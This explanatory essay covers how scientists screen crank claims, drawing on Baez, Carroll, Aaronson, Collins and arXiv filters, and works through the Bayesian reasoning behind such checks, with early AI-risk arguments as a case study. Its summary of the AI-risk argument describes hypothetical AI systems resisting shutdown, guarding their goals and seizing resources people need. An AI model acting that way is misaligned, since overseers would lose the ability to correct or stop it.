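# How scientists screen out cranks, and how AI risk arguments fared

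## Dismissing a claim without reading it

Scientists receive more claims than they can assess. Physicists with public email addresses get messages from strangers who think they have overturned relativity, mathematicians get proofs of famous conjectures, and journal editors get manuscripts from unknown authors. Finding the mistake in one of these can take an afternoon or a month, so most specialists first check a few things they can see in a minute: who wrote it, where it appeared, how much it claims, and whether it contains any mathematics. They then read only the ones that still look promising.

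Dismissing claims without reading them saves a great deal of time, but occasionally a dismissed claim is right. Early arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic make a good case study, because some came from outside universities and journals and the claim was about as large as a claim can be. Whether those arguments deserved a reading is a separate question from whether they are correct.

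Peer review, in which unpaid volunteers vet a paper before a journal prints it, had problems long before chatbots, but requests to reviewers have now reached an unprecedented level, according to Il Post's *Il lavoro di chi rivede gli articoli scientifici si è molto complicato* (2026). The article attributes this partly to language models, which have made scientists more productive, especially those who use ChatGPT to tidy their English. The same tools help people make weak work look plausible, so reviewers take longer to find the errors. Good prose used to be a quick sign of a serious author, but according to an analysis quoted by Gizmodo, "traditional signals of scientific quality such as language complexity are becoming unreliable". In May 2026 arXiv, the site where physicists post papers ahead of review, responded to a flood of machine-written articles by announcing consequences for some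 of the people who submit them, as Physics World reported. A physics newsletter, *We are in the era of Science Slop*, raises the concern that the flood will bury many genuine breakthroughs.

Here, a *check* is one surface sign that a reader uses to judge a work before reading it, such as the author's standing or the venue. A *screen* is a set of checks that a reader uses to decide whether to read the work. A few scientists have written theirs down as checklists. *Dismissal* means declining to read or assess a claim, as opposed to assessing it and finding it false. A *false dismissal* occurs when a screen leads a reader to discard work that was right.

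A *crank* is someone who persistently advances a claim that specialists regard as worthless and who does not respond to correction. A person with a correct but unpopular idea can meet the first half of this definition for years. The second half is harder to establish. If every specialist throws away a person's letter without replying, no one learns whether its author would have listened to a correction. A reader who calls the author a crank after a one-minute look is guessing at the second half, perhaps correctly, from experience with other people who wrote similar letters.

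Some of the AI arguments came from the community around Less Wrong, a discussion forum on reasoning, which Topher Hallquist accused of "crackpot tendencies". According to the reply *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, his article consisted mostly of complaints that the community's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, held false or overconfident beliefs. Whether or not he was right, Hallquist had engaged with particular beliefs and objected to them, so he was not dismissing anyone in the sense defined here.

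### Unread, unlikely, false and bunk

Four attitudes towards a claim run together easily in conversation.

Not reading a claim doesn't commit a person to an opinion about it. Most specialists never open most of the sound papers in neighbouring fields, and they think no worse of those papers.

Someone can think a claim is unlikely and still read the argument for it. A mining company may put the chance of ore under a hill at one in fifty and still pay for a survey, provided a find would be worth more than fifty surveys. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argued that if there is even a small chance that machines will surpass human intelligence, people would do well to think about what form this might take and whether they can influence it.

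Of the four attitudes, only judging a claim false after studying it equips someone to tell others where the mistake is. Someone who calls a claim *bunk* may not have studied it at all, yet implies that nobody else needs to either.

Scientists can go from not having examined an idea to thinking their field has rejected it, without anyone being dishonest. Someone who has not read a paper remarks that it is probably wrong. Colleagues assume the speaker has read it, and in time they come to believe that the field looked into the idea and rejected it.

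Sarah Constantin tried to distinguish bunk from false claims in *What is bunk?*, a Less Wrong post she published as SarahC on 8 May 2010. She considered only factual claims that seem unlikely but not impossible, and excluded those that anyone could refute by looking up data. In her view, people ask "Is this bunk?" when they don't know enough to refute a claim and want to know whether it is a legitimate subject of inquiry.

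Her examples of bunk were perpetual motion machines, elementary proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the theory that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. She thought the claim that geoengineering would work against global warming was probably false, "but not quite bunk". Her historical example of a false but respectable claim was the belief of nineteenth-century geologists that gradual processes had created geological formations. Modern geology kept much of this gradualism, so it is not the best example, but her distinction still holds because a claim can be worth a career of investigation and turn out wrong.

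Constantin put a few claims between her two groups and marked them as possibly bunk. One was that "the Singularity", here meaning a runaway process in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent still, would come within 100 years. This claim troubled her because it seemed implausible and she did not have the background to evaluate it, yet Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate on the forum, showed none of the usual signs of pseudoscience. He did not ask readers to take things on faith, and he was alert to fallacies.

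Constantin noticed that the question "what is likely enough to be worth investigating?" seems to defeat itself, because only some investigation can show how likely a claim is. She suggested working in stages, looking into the claim a little, then stopping if it looks worse or continuing if it looks better. A screen is the stage that takes the least effort. Someone who stops there has learned little, which is fine so long as they remember it. Constantin would not go even that far for some claims (she was content to assume that a person who reports abduction by aliens is a fraud or a nut), but she added that the whole arrangement relies on somebody doing the reading.

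A commenter on the post, steven0461, objected that no idea is worth or not worth investigating in itself, because people differ in how hard it would be for them to investigate and how much they care about the answer. Constantin agreed, and the objection seems right. It also shows that calling a claim "bunk" is a much stronger judgment than declining to read it. People can nearly always defend saying that a claim is not worth their own time, since they know how busy they are. To say that it is not worth anyone's time, they need some idea of what other people know and could easily find out, which they can't learn from a glance at the title page.

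Another commenter, Roko, was angrier about the whole practice. He compared academia's filter to cutting one's internet connection to stop spam, and thought academia might lose more by ignoring Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI than it could ever have lost to all the crackpots together. Constantin shared some of the worry but replied that institutions need some filter or crackpots will swamp them. Roko's comparison also holds only if the ignored idea was a good one, which a reader can't know before opening the text. Such a reader can still ask how often texts that look like this one turn out to be good, and how much a mistake would matter.

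### The AI risk argument

The AI risk argument is that AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals we did not intend, with catastrophic results. Versions differ, but the core is that people will sooner or later build machines that match human intelligence, unless some disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Those machines will lead to others far more intelligent than any person, because designing machines takes intelligence, and better designers produce better designs. A highly intelligent machine will pursue whatever goals it has, and its intelligence does not guarantee that those goals are good. Giving a machine exactly the goals people want is difficult. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goals unchanged and controls more resources, so even a machine with harmless-looking goals will tend to resist shutdown and take things that people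 need. If the machine is far more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it, which could lead to a permanent loss of human control, or extinction.

The Singularity that Constantin had doubts about is only part of the argument. The premises about building ever more intelligent machines lead to a forecast of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. Many people have welcomed that prospect. Chalmers listed a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers. The premises about goals turn the forecast into a warning. Someone who finds the forecast absurd has a reason to doubt the warning too, but someone who only thinks the forecast is a century too early may not have one.

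### Six early texts

These six texts span almost fifty years, from a paper on machine design to a full-length book on the danger:

- Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine which surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".
- Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation, tried to describe how to design an AI that would remain benevolent however intelligent it became.
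- Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this.
- Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, warned that people tend to overestimate how well they understand AI and may therefore fail to prepare for it.
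- Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, set out the case for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises, so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny, and then asked how people might get a good outcome.
- Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book from Oxford University Press, examined how machines might come to surpass people, how fast that might happen and whether one of them could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

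Good fits the list least well. He was a statistician who gave his affiliations as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. His opening sentence is close to the opposite of a warning: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The caution in his most famous passage comes in its closing condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. When Chalmers quoted the passage 45 years later, he stopped just before that condition. Good belongs in the list mainly because later writers built on the mechanism he described.

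Chalmers thought in 2010 that specialists had left this literature unread. He wrote that Good's article had been "largely unappreciated at the time", despite Good's eminence, and that later discussion took place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He guessed that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. In the same year Constantin wrote that she did not know of any computer scientists who spent time as Singularity sceptics. These are the impressions of two people, and Chalmers named exceptions, including Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Still, both accounts are more consistent with a field that had mostly not examined the arguments than with one that had examined them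 and found a mistake.

The six texts are a sample of those that became known, which limits what anyone can learn from them, and they leave out other known texts. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, includes a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) also starts its history with him. Adding Turing would make the sample look more distinguished, while adding Yudkowsky's 1996 web article would make it look less so. According to Chalmers, that article predicted a singularity by 2021, and by 2010 it was labelled "obsolete".

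There must also be forum posts and private manuscripts on the same theme that nobody cites any more. They may well have scored worse on any screen, since a professorship or an Oxford imprint helps a text become known. We can therefore use the six works to see how a screen would have treated them, but not to estimate what share of all such writing deserved a reader. The six are also not independent cases. Yudkowsky wrote two of them, Bostrom co-edited the volume that contains the second, and Chalmers returned to the subject after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

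## The checklists and how scientists use them

The best-known checklist began on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that came before web forums. Anyone could post a theory of physics there, and many did. In 1992, John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California who moderated a physics group, wrote a points system for rating these theories. He revised it in 1998.

The 1998 rules of Baez's *Crackpot Index* start every author at −5 points. They add 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 2 for each clearly vacuous statement and 3 for each logically inconsistent one. Sticking to such a statement despite careful correction adds 5 points, as does writing "Einstien". Authors get 10 points for each new term they fail to define properly, and 10 for saying that their theory is conceptually right and only needs someone else to put it into equations. Suggesting that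 they deserve a Nobel Prize adds 20.

Baez's checklist gives authors 10 points for comparing themselves favourably to Einstein, 20 for Newton, and 40 for Galileo if they also claim to face a modern Inquisition. Alleging a conspiracy by the scientific establishment or likening critics to Nazis also scores 40, as much as forty false statements or about thirteen contradictions. In the 1993 version, a contradiction scored only 2 points.

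Baez doesn't explain these weights, but the reason is probably that competent physicists make false statements fairly often and hardly ever bring up the Inquisition. The largest single penalty is about content, though. An author gets 50 points for claiming a revolutionary theory while giving no concrete testable predictions. Baez names no score at which an author becomes a crackpot. Many of the points are added per statement, so a long text will usually score worse than a short one of the same quality.

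Chris Caldwell adapted the index for a discussion list about prime numbers. In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, he calls it partly a joke but says it contains serious signs. He deducts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics. Baez deducts nothing for publications and adds 10 points for anyone who mentions having gone to school as if it were evidence of sanity. Robert Park doesn't use points in *The seven warning signs of bogus science*. He tells readers to be wary of discoverers who take a claim straight to the media, work in isolation, complain of suppression or need new laws of nature to explain what they observed.

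Physicists tend to write these lists as comedy. In *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017), the sociologist Harry Collins and his co-authors Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo suspect that the jokes relieve some stress, since the people discarding the ideas can't be certain that the ideas are wrong. The paper also mentions a less kind reading, that the lists are a ritual of public shaming.

### Learn the field first

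Unlike Baez, who wrote for people who have to read strange theories, the physicist Sean Carroll addressed the people who write them. In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist*, Carroll (2007) told them, with a good deal of sarcasm, that scientists cannot study every hypothesis and so give less attention to claims that conflict with what they already know. He then listed three things a challenger could do to get a hearing.

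The challenger must first acquire basic competence in the field. Someone with a theory that unites all the forces should have mastered elementary physics and understand the basics of quantum field theory. Someone with a perpetual-motion machine should know mechanical and electrical engineering and the first law of thermodynamics. Carroll pointed readers to the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's list of subjects and said that hundreds of graduate students complete a similar curriculum every year.

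Carroll gave two reasons for this demand. First, most of what physicists have learned is right, at least within some range of conditions, so a person who hasn't learned it is in no position to see beyond it. Second, the challenger is asking busy people to spend time on his work, so in fairness he should have spent time on theirs. Carroll added that if a theory requires a huge number of physicists to have made the same elementary mistake for years, the mistake is more likely to be the challenger's.

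A self-taught person could meet this demand, since Carroll asks for knowledge rather than a degree. The demand works best in a subject like physics, where people broadly agree on what a newcomer has to learn.

Carroll's second requirement is that challengers confront the obvious objections. Suppose a paper claims that dark matter is unnecessary, and its abstract conflicts with perturbation theory, a standard method of calculation. A cosmologist will glance at the introduction for a paragraph explaining why the usual result doesn't apply, and throw the paper away if there isn't one. This check takes about a minute, but only a cosmologist would know which paragraph to look for.

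Finally, challengers must present the discovery clearly enough that others can use it without their help. In physics, that means stating it mathematically. For an experiment, they must describe the apparatus well enough for others to repeat the work, and the more accepted science the result contradicts, the more dramatic the effect must be.

Carroll ended by telling his readers that they are not Galileo. In the comments, Gina asked whether anyone had ever met an amateur who made the comparison. Neil B. replied that few amateurs claim Galileo's stature, but that they resent the refusal to look through the telescope. Neither Carroll nor Baez offered any counts, so their lists record what experienced people remember about their mail.

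### Judging only the text

Carroll's post inspired the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to write a list for mathematics in January 2008. Several people had asked him about a preprint on graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. The author claimed to have a fast method. Aaronson replied that if he read all such papers he would have no time for anything else. The mathematician László Babai set everything else aside to study the paper, and its author withdrew the claim after the error was found.

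In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asked how a reader can decide within ten minutes whether a paper claiming a breakthrough is worth reading. He admitted that he would pay more attention to a famous theorist than to an unknown author. He saw an obvious danger of elitism in this, so he limited his list to what a reader can infer from the text.

Some of the ten signs take only seconds to spot: the paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics, it doesn't build on earlier work, it spends pages on material every specialist knows, or it dwells on the deep philosophical implications of its result.

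Other signs require a reader to follow the argument at least roughly. The authors may have misunderstood the question, or they may go straight into technicalities without a new idea. They may promise a proof in the abstract but say by the end that the method "seems to work". They may also fail to discuss that their approach conflicts with a known impossibility result, or that it would prove something much stronger that may well be false.

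The tenth sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson called this sign the hardest to apply and often the decisive one. He compared it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told that you are in Beijing. You might see Chinese signs and be unable to disprove the claim, but you would know that you hadn't crossed an ocean.

Even specialists can disagree about whether a paper shows these signs. "PRIMES is in P", a celebrated and correct paper, gives a fast method for testing whether a number is prime. A commenter said it had no new idea, did not build on earlier work and used weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed on all three points. When he first read the paper, he saw a big new idea, a reason nobody had tried it before and a serious use of earlier results in number theory. He could see these things only because he knew what other people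 had tried.

### A bet against 103 pages

Aaronson had to make this kind of judgment in public in August 2010. On August 6, according to MIT News' *3 questions*, Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, e-mailed a group of researchers a 103-page document that claimed to settle the most important open question in computer science.

Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most specialists expected the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute was offering a million dollars for a proof either way.

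Aaronson was on holiday and had not studied Deolalikar's document when he wrote *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*. He conceded that the document was well written, handled the history of the problem competently and seemed to contain interesting new ideas. He then promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if Deolalikar won it. He said he had not found the flaw, but long experience with competent attempts that failed had convinced him there was one.

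Other people read the proof. About a day later Dick Lipton and Ken Regan published a list of four possible problems, and within roughly a week specialists agreed that the proof, as it stood, was fatally flawed. Aaronson thanked them but admitted that such a heroic effort would not be practical several times a year. He therefore explained in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* how he had guessed that the proof was wrong. He wrote that readers should not worry about the author's credentials, because doing so is unfair and has led to catastrophic mistakes in the history of mathematics.

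Aaronson's most important sign that a proof is wrong is that its author can't immediately explain why it fails for certain easier problems. In the problem called 3SAT, each condition on a list requires at least one of three particular switches to be in a given position, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies the whole list. Nobody knows a fast way to do this. If each condition mentions only two switches, the problem is called 2SAT, and fast methods exist. An argument that 3SAT is hard must therefore fail when someone applies it to 2SAT, or else it would also prove that 2SAT is hard, which is false. Aaronson was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this test. This was also close to the main flaw that specialists found in Deolalikar's proof.

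Some other signs concern layout and tone. Deolalikar's paper lacked the usual sequence of lemmas (small intermediate results), theorems and proofs, a structure that makes errors much easier to find. Its first draft contained philosophical reflections and profuse thanks. Aaronson also looks for weaker results along the way, since someone who has taken forty steps beyond current knowledge should be able to show the first three.

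One of Aaronson's signs was a prejudice against descriptive complexity, which studies how hard problems are by looking at the logical language needed to state them. He associated the field with people fooling themselves, and Deolalikar relied heavily on it. Aaronson guessed correctly that the error lay there, and said he was almost embarrassed by how little understanding had gone into the guess. When Albert Atserias objected that this was unfair to the field, Aaronson agreed and compared his reasoning to profiling airport passengers, but he still thought the sign counted for something in combination with others.

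A commenter suggested adding the use of physics to the list, since it seemed suspicious in a purely logical problem. Aaronson rejected the suggestion because he knew of a well-established connection between randomly generated SAT problems and statistical physics.

Other mathematicians also adopted quick first checks. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) presents Aaronson's signs, among others, as an initial screen. It appeared after Deolalikar's proof and an apparently unsound proof of another famous conjecture had made the news.

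### The JVG algorithm

In March 2026 people wrote to Aaronson about the "JVG algorithm", which its authors had named after themselves. Popular articles said it could allow a quantum computer with only 5,000 physical qubits, the machine's basic units, to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption. Shor's algorithm, the known quantum method for doing this, includes a step that computes an enormous number of remainders at once. The JVG authors proposed to compute the remainders in advance on an ordinary computer and then load them into the quantum one.

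Aaronson's *The "JVG algorithm" is crap* refutes the algorithm in a few lines. The number of remainders grows exponentially with the length of the number being factored, and so does the time needed to compute and load them. The method is therefore hopeless on large numbers, though it can look good on tiny ones. For RSA-2048, the number of remainders would have more than 600 digits.

After the refutation, Aaronson asked what might have raised suspicion in someone who knew nothing about quantum algorithms. He gave two signs. The authors had posted the paper on Preprints.org instead of arXiv, and clickbait sites had spread the claim while reputable science news outlets ignored it. He considered adding the first sign to his Ten Signs, a list he had limited in 2008 to checks on a paper's text. William Gasarch suggested adding the authors' choice of name, for which Baez already assigns 20 points.

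The venue only helps people who can't follow the refutation, such as a journalist with an hour to decide whether to run the story. They are also the people least able to recognise an exception, a real breakthrough in an unusual venue. Another commenter, Alison Miller, pointed out that arXiv's new requirement for an English version of every paper had some pure mathematicians looking for alternatives, so a breakthrough could plausibly appear somewhere else.

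### Ten physicists and a paper about LIGO

In these lists, a few scientists say what they look for. Collins tried to find out what specialists do when they receive an unorthodox paper. In late 2010 a physicist whom he calls "John Clapham" sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that LIGO, an observatory built to detect gravitational waves with laser light, could never work. LIGO's light travels through a vacuum, and Clapham claimed that an effect would appear only if the light travelled through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass. If he was right, an international effort costing about a billion dollars was bound to fail.

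Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and his paper contained the usual equations. A physicist in the field told Collins the paper was professionally done. A reader who checked only for a university address and some mathematics would have let it through.

In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes sending the paper to a dozen scientists who worked on gravitational waves. He wanted to know what they would do if a colleague passed it on, not whether Clapham was right. Ten replied: five very senior scientists, three leading theorists and two analysts who were more junior but well established. Two of the ten had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham and none had heard of the paper. None intended to study it further, although two said they would ask someone else's opinion.

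Their reasons had little to do with the argument about vacuums. Four mentioned that Clapham mostly cited himself and a small circle of papers in obscure journals. Several recognised it as the type of paper that claims relativity is wrong, and thought the time for considering such claims had long passed. One senior theorist had kept reading such papers until the mid-1990s, decades after most of his colleagues stopped. Only one respondent said he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds, because he had once done calculations that disagreed with it. Collins notes that those calculations rested on premises Clapham was disputing.

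Collins extracted eight cues from the replies, including subtle matters of style, never having heard of the journal or the author, the author's thin record, the closed circle of citations, and the stale subject. He then asked which of them an outsider could use, and tested this on himself, as someone who had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. He hadn't heard of the journal or the author either, but he couldn't conclude anything from that, because he didn't know which ones a physicist should have heard of. The citations weren't much help because, as one respondent pointed out, Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. The only cue he could use was the stale subject. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

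Ten people from one close-knit field can't show how physicists in general behave, and they knew that someone was studying their answers. But they agreed strongly, and Collins was mainly interested in how they judged. Some of them volunteered that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. It seems they were not in this case, because LIGO later detected gravitational waves. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) reports a remarkable consensus among mainstream physicists that the detection was sound, although critics outside the mainstream posted other interpretations within days.

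### arXiv's filters

arXiv has to make such decisions every day, and it has added obstacles over the years. Since 1996 its moderators have been able to move doubtful papers by professional physicists into a low-status category called general physics, which insiders know to take less seriously. Since 2004 new authors have needed an endorsement from established ones or a suitable affiliation. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, described the people it trusts as "our friends and the friends of our friends".

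It also has software that checks each submission before a moderator sees it. One filter compares the paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. The other ignores the content and measures how often the author uses the most common words, which also indicates membership in a community. A person looks more closely at papers that match neither pattern well.

Ginsparg checked the filters' results from July 2014 to July 2015. In that period, arXiv rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers they could process. They had also flagged 91% of the papers that moderators moved to general physics. These figures, from *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017), measure agreement with the moderators, not whether the papers were correct. The paper gives no figure for how many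 acceptable submissions the filters flagged by mistake.

The three researchers wanted to know whether the filters could spot technically competent papers that specialists no longer take seriously. Collins and Luis Reyes-Galindo, who had trained as a physicist, each chose two papers from subjects they knew well.

- Joseph Weber, who founded the field of gravitational-wave detection, claimed in 1996 with a co-author to have found a correlation between gamma-ray bursts and signals in his detectors. The result would have been worth a Nobel Prize. By then physicists had disbelieved Weber's detections for some twenty years, and Collins could find no one in the field who had read the paper. The filters did not flag it.
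- A 1989 paper reported that detectors in Rome and Maryland had recorded signals around the time of the supernova SN1987A. By accepted theory, the source would have had to turn 2,400 times the mass of the Sun entirely into energy. The filters found nothing fringe about it, though it would have had a second look to decide which category it belonged in.
- V. M. Mostepanenko, a respected theorist, returned in 2015 to a dispute about measuring the Casimir effect, a tiny force between closely spaced surfaces. Most of the field had lost interest. The researchers give no separate filter result for this paper, but it had been on arXiv since November 2014.
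- Robert Beyer's 1978 paper on the pressure of sound waves appeared in a highly ranked journal. Reyes-Galindo and his co-authors cited it until a referee told them that it came out of a silly quarrel. The filters would accept it as normal.

By contrast, the filters would have flagged Clapham's paper. They can catch people who write like outsiders, but they miss former insiders whose colleagues no longer believe them.

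The test used only four papers, which the researchers chose because they expected the filters to miss them, so it can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The researchers also admit that Beyer's poor reputation rests on one referee's opinion and that some physicists still valued Mostepanenko's work.

### Domain discrimination

Collins and his co-authors call the missing skill *domain discrimination*, a specialist's sense of which claims in a field to take seriously and which to ignore. They regard it as tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working and talking with others in the field and can't fully write down as rules. Published papers don't contain it, because physicists who stop believing a colleague seldom publish an article saying so.

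A layperson can therefore read many scientific papers on a subject and still be misled. Collins's example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa told parliament in 1999 that there was a large scientific literature describing the HIV drug AZT as dangerous, and urged members to read it online. The papers existed, and leading scientists had written some of them. But by then almost all mainstream researchers agreed on giving the drug briefly to pregnant women to protect their babies. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that the resulting policy caused 10,000 avoidable deaths.

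Readers can use domain discrimination to learn what specialists believe, but Collins and colleagues stress that they are not judging who is right. Specialists' beliefs are better evidence when the specialists have at some point examined the question. Physicists ignored Clapham after their field had spent decades answering attacks on relativity. Chalmers thought that academics had never given the intelligence explosion that kind of attention. If so, an AI researcher had less basis for feeling in 2005 that the subject was disreputable than a physicist had for feeling that way about Clapham, though both might have felt equally sure.

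### Four checks and a group for conduct

Most of the signs on these lists fall under four checks: the author, the venue, the size of the claim and the formalism. A fifth group covers conduct.

| Group | What the reader looks at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Standing, record and knowledge of the field | Caldwell gives credit for refereed papers; Carroll expects basic competence; nine of the ten physicists who answered Collins did not know the author |
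| Venue | Where the work appeared and who reported it | Aaronson noticed Preprints.org and the clickbait sites |
| Size of claim | How much would have to change if the claim were true, and whether the methods seem strong enough | Park distrusts new laws of nature; Aaronson looks for weak techniques and for results that prove too much |
| Formalism | Whether definitions, equations or proofs let others test the claim line by line | Baez charges for undefined terms and missing equations; Aaronson wants lemmas, theorems and proofs |
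| Conduct | How the author treats critics, objections and earlier work | Baez charges for ignoring correction and alleging conspiracies; Carroll expects an answer to known objections |

A few signs don't fit neatly into the table's categories. The use of TeX belongs under formalism only because people who write proofs usually typeset them that way. Baez's 50 points for a theory without testable predictions can go there too, since the complaint is again that nobody can test the claim, though a prediction doesn't have to be mathematical. The 2SAT test belongs with the size of the claim because it catches arguments that prove too much, but it is hardly a surface sign, since only someone who understands the problem can apply it. The table also leaves out staleness, which counted most against Clapham's paper. Readers can recognize staleness only if they know the field's history.

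A person's conduct is the most direct evidence of whether they are a crank, but it is hard to judge from a single text. Joe Fitzsimons, commenting on Carroll's post, divided non-physicists with revolutionary theories into those who accept a correction and those who insist they are right whatever anyone shows them. He wrote that it can be hard to tell the two apart from a first letter. He got few such letters and didn't mind answering them, but he thought that for physicists in general, the risk of a long argument with the second kind was a strong reason not to reply to either.

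## What a failed check says about a claim

A check works much like a medical test. Some healthy people test positive and some sick people test negative, so a doctor interpreting a result needs to know how often each error happens and how common the disease is. Similarly, some correct authors fail a check and some cranks pass it. A failed check should make a reader less confident in a claim, and the reader can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory.

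The rule is simplest with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 that a claim is right mean that out of 100 claims like it, 1 is right and 99 are wrong. The share of claims of a given kind that turn out right, here 1 in 100, is their *base rate*. The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is how probable the sign is if the claim is right, divided by how probable it is if the claim is wrong. The reader multiplies the two:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

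Suppose that 30% of right claims and 90% of wrong ones come from authors unknown in the field (these numbers are invented). Failing the author check then has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or 1/3, and lowers the odds that a claim is right from 1:99 to 1:297. Passing has a ratio of 70/10, or 7, and raises the odds to 7:99. A pass moves the odds further than a failure because most claims are wrong and most wrong claims fail, so failure is the expected result.

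Suppose the claim fails four checks, on its author, venue, size and formalism, and each failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the checks are independent, the combined ratio is (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, and the odds fall to 1 to 8,019.

Baez, Carroll and Aaronson gave no likelihood ratios for the signs on their lists, so readers have to guess them, and only half of each ratio is easy to guess. A physicist who has seen hundreds of wrong theories without equations knows that wrong theories often lack them. But the physicist has seen far fewer right theories from strangers, and may have little idea how often those lack equations too.

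### Overlapping checks

A claim that fails one of the usual checks is more likely to fail another, both among right claims and among wrong ones, so the checks aren't independent. Someone outside the universities has few colleagues who could teach them the formal style or tell them where to send a paper. Outsiders therefore tend to fail the author, venue and formalism checks together, whether they are right or wrong. A reader who already knows that the author is an outsider expects an odd venue and learns little from seeing one.

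Yudkowsky gave a simple example of overlapping evidence in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). If a lawn sprinkler is running, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 90%. If it is night, the probability is 9%, because the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night. To work out the probability when it is night and the sprinkler is running, one also has to know that night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. The probability is then 90%, the same as for the sprinkler alone.

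To allow for overlap, a reader has to work out each likelihood ratio among claims that have already failed the earlier checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 88% of outsiders' right claims and 90% of their wrong ones appear outside the journals. For an outsider, the venue check then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, so failing it barely changes the odds. If the formalism check is just as weak, only the checks on the author and the size of the claim keep their ratios of 1/3. The combined ratio is then 1/9, and the odds that the claim is right are 1 to 891. By treating the checks as independent, the reader made the claim look about nine times less likely than it was.

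An odd venue can count heavily against an insider, though, because a professor could easily have sent the paper to a good journal. If 1% of insiders' correct claims and 10% of their wrong ones appear outside the journals, the likelihood ratio is 1/10.

### When a claim is worth reading

Whether a claim is worth reading depends on the probability *p* that it is right, the value *V* of finding that out, and the time *T* it takes to read, with *V* and *T* measured in the same units. Reading always takes *T* but gains *V* only if the claim is right, so the average gain over not reading is *pV* − *T*. Reading is therefore worthwhile when *V* is greater than *T*/*p*.

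It helps to measure both value and cost in hours of work. At odds of 1 to 891, *p* is 1/892. If reading the claim takes ten hours, *V* must exceed 8,920 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work. The threshold depends a great deal on how the reader treats overlap:

| In the invented example | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is right | Value needed to justify ten hours |
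|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1,000 hours |
| Four failed checks with the weight of two | 1/9 | 1 to 891 | 8,920 hours |
| Four independent failed checks | 1/81 | 1 to 8,019 | 80,200 hours |

A proof of a famous conjecture might save a whole field 8,920 hours. A small improvement to a known theorem probably wouldn't.

This rule is simplified. It leaves out the chance that the reader won't recognise a correct claim, and it leaves out the value of finding a mistake, even though the people who found the mistakes in Deolalikar's proof helped everyone else. *V* also differs between readers, as steven0461 pointed out to Constantin, and it is smaller if somebody else is about to read the claim. The reader has to estimate *V* without relying on the author's word, because otherwise an author could get anyone's attention by promising enough.

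Investigating in stages, as Constantin advises, can greatly reduce reading time. Suppose ten minutes with each text lets the reader rule out 99% of the wrong claims while keeping 90% of the right ones. Out of 892 claims like the one in the example, about ten remain, and on average nearly one of those is right. The reader spends ten hours on each of the remaining claims only, so the average time per claim drops from ten hours to about 17 minutes, and *V* needs to exceed only about 274 hours. Few people can rule out 99% of wrong claims in ten minutes. Aaronson may be able to do it for P versus NP with his 2SAT test, but someone from another field couldn't.

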